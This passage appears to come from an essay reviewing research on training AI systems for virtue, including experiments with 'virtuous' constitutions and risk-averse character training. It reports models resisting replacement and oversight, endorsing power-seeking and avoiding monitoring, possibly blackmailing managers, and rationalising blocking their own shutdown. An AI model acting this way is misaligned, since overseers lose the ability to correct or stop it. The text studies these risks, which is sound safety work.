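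The critic who raised the point about aggression also argued that if we could reliably train a system to be virtuous, we could probably also train it to value humanity the way we want, so virtue would be a less useful target. Someone answered that we have some idea how to bring people up to be virtuous, but it isn't clear what bringing them up to be good consequentialists would mean. The critic replied that people, unlike AI systems, are born with much of what virtue requires. The experiments on written constitutions only partly answer this important objection, because they show that models can pick up an outlook but not how well it lasts.

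According to the post, another advantage of a virtuous system is that it might keep its values if people tried to train it to cause harm. But keeping one's values from being changed is one of the instrumental aims that worried Omohundro and Bostrom. If a system has a slightly wrong idea of justice, its operators will want to correct it, but by the system's own standard the correction will make it less just. The disposition that protects a good system from harmful training would therefore also lead a mistaken system to resist correction.

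### A constitution with dignity in it

Implementations of virtue ethics in AI systems are still at an early stage, according to the survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025). It also reports complaints that the virtues are hard to define and that people don't agree on a single set of them.

The experiment closest to this question doesn't favour the conjecture. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained language models on three constitutions. The first was a general list of principles for a helpful and harmless assistant. The second, based on Aristotelian ethics, told the model to pursue excellence suited to its abilities and to value autonomy, self-worth, dignity, honesty, temperance and justice. The third, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, told the model to accept the ends that people set for it.

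The researchers then asked the models whether they would say each of 779 statements on topics such as gaining power, acquiring wealth and avoiding human monitoring. The virtuous models gave the worrying answer more often than the other models, whatever the amount of training, and the subordinate models gave it least often. When the researchers took a model that already had the general constitution and gave it more training on the virtuous one, its answers became more worrying.

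They also tested behaviour, since a model's statements might not match its actions. In one test, another model played a user who pressed the tested model to give up something, such as control of a process or access to computers. In another, the tested model read staff emails reporting, for instance, that the organisation planned to replace it or require it to seek approval for its actions. The virtuous models resisted more than the subordinate ones in both tests. On ordinary harms, such as helping with weapons or harassment, the virtuous models were much safer than the subordinate ones, which did what people told them.

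The result depends a great deal on what the researchers wrote into the constitution. If we teach a model that an excellent agent values its autonomy and dignity, we should expect it to object to losing them. A constitution that stressed how Aristotle's citizens take turns in office, and how a good man may step aside for a friend, might give different results. The score in the email test also covers behaviour ranging from asking the organisation to reconsider, which may be just what a good employee would do, to blackmailing a manager.

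Del Pinal and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that a different idea of flourishing would have to give lower priority to a strong sense of identity, the pursuit of excellence and the right to demand reasons for outside interference, and that the result would arguably look like their subordinate agent. Their argument seems hasty, because a person can care deeply about all three and still accept a decision that she has argued against. Socrates, for example, argued with the jury that condemned him and then refused to escape from prison.

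Still, the experiment shows how the ratings in Grietzer's rule could go wrong. A system that had learnt that a self-respecting agent resists arbitrary control wouldn't regard blocking its own shutdown as base. It might rate the act at 0.9 if it thought the operators' reasons were poor, and it would then go ahead under the rule. A designer who wanted to avoid this would have to cover accepting other people's decisions in the description of virtue itself.

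The wording may matter too. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make models cautious about gambling with resources, because a cautious AI system might accept modest pay for cooperating rather than risk a rebellion. A suitably cautious agent prefers a certain 40 dollars to an even chance of 100, but prefers a 75% chance of 600 dollars to a certain 5. On all four models, statements of character such as "I am risk-averse" worked better than instructions about what to do in certain situations.

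The researchers compared this with training on worked answers to gambling questions. When they changed the form of the questions, the best character-trained versions of two models chose correctly in 90% and 95% of cases on average, against 46% to 57% for the versions trained on worked answers. On the other two models, training on worked answers did as well or better. As a side effect of the character training, all four models came to prefer smaller, sooner rewards over larger, later ones. That might make a system less interested in its long-term survival, but the researchers hadn't intended it, and a different description of character could presumably have the opposite effect.

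None of these experiments compares acting well with pursuing a goal. Del Pinal and colleagues compared different characters, and Dhoot and colleagues compared a character with worked examples. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers train one model to have a certain character and another to achieve a certain result, then test which does more to gain power or avoid shutdown. Theorists have also tended to leave the question aside. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, doesn't cover agents with preferences about their own actions, although it allows that an agent with an aversion to seeking power might be unlikely to seek it.
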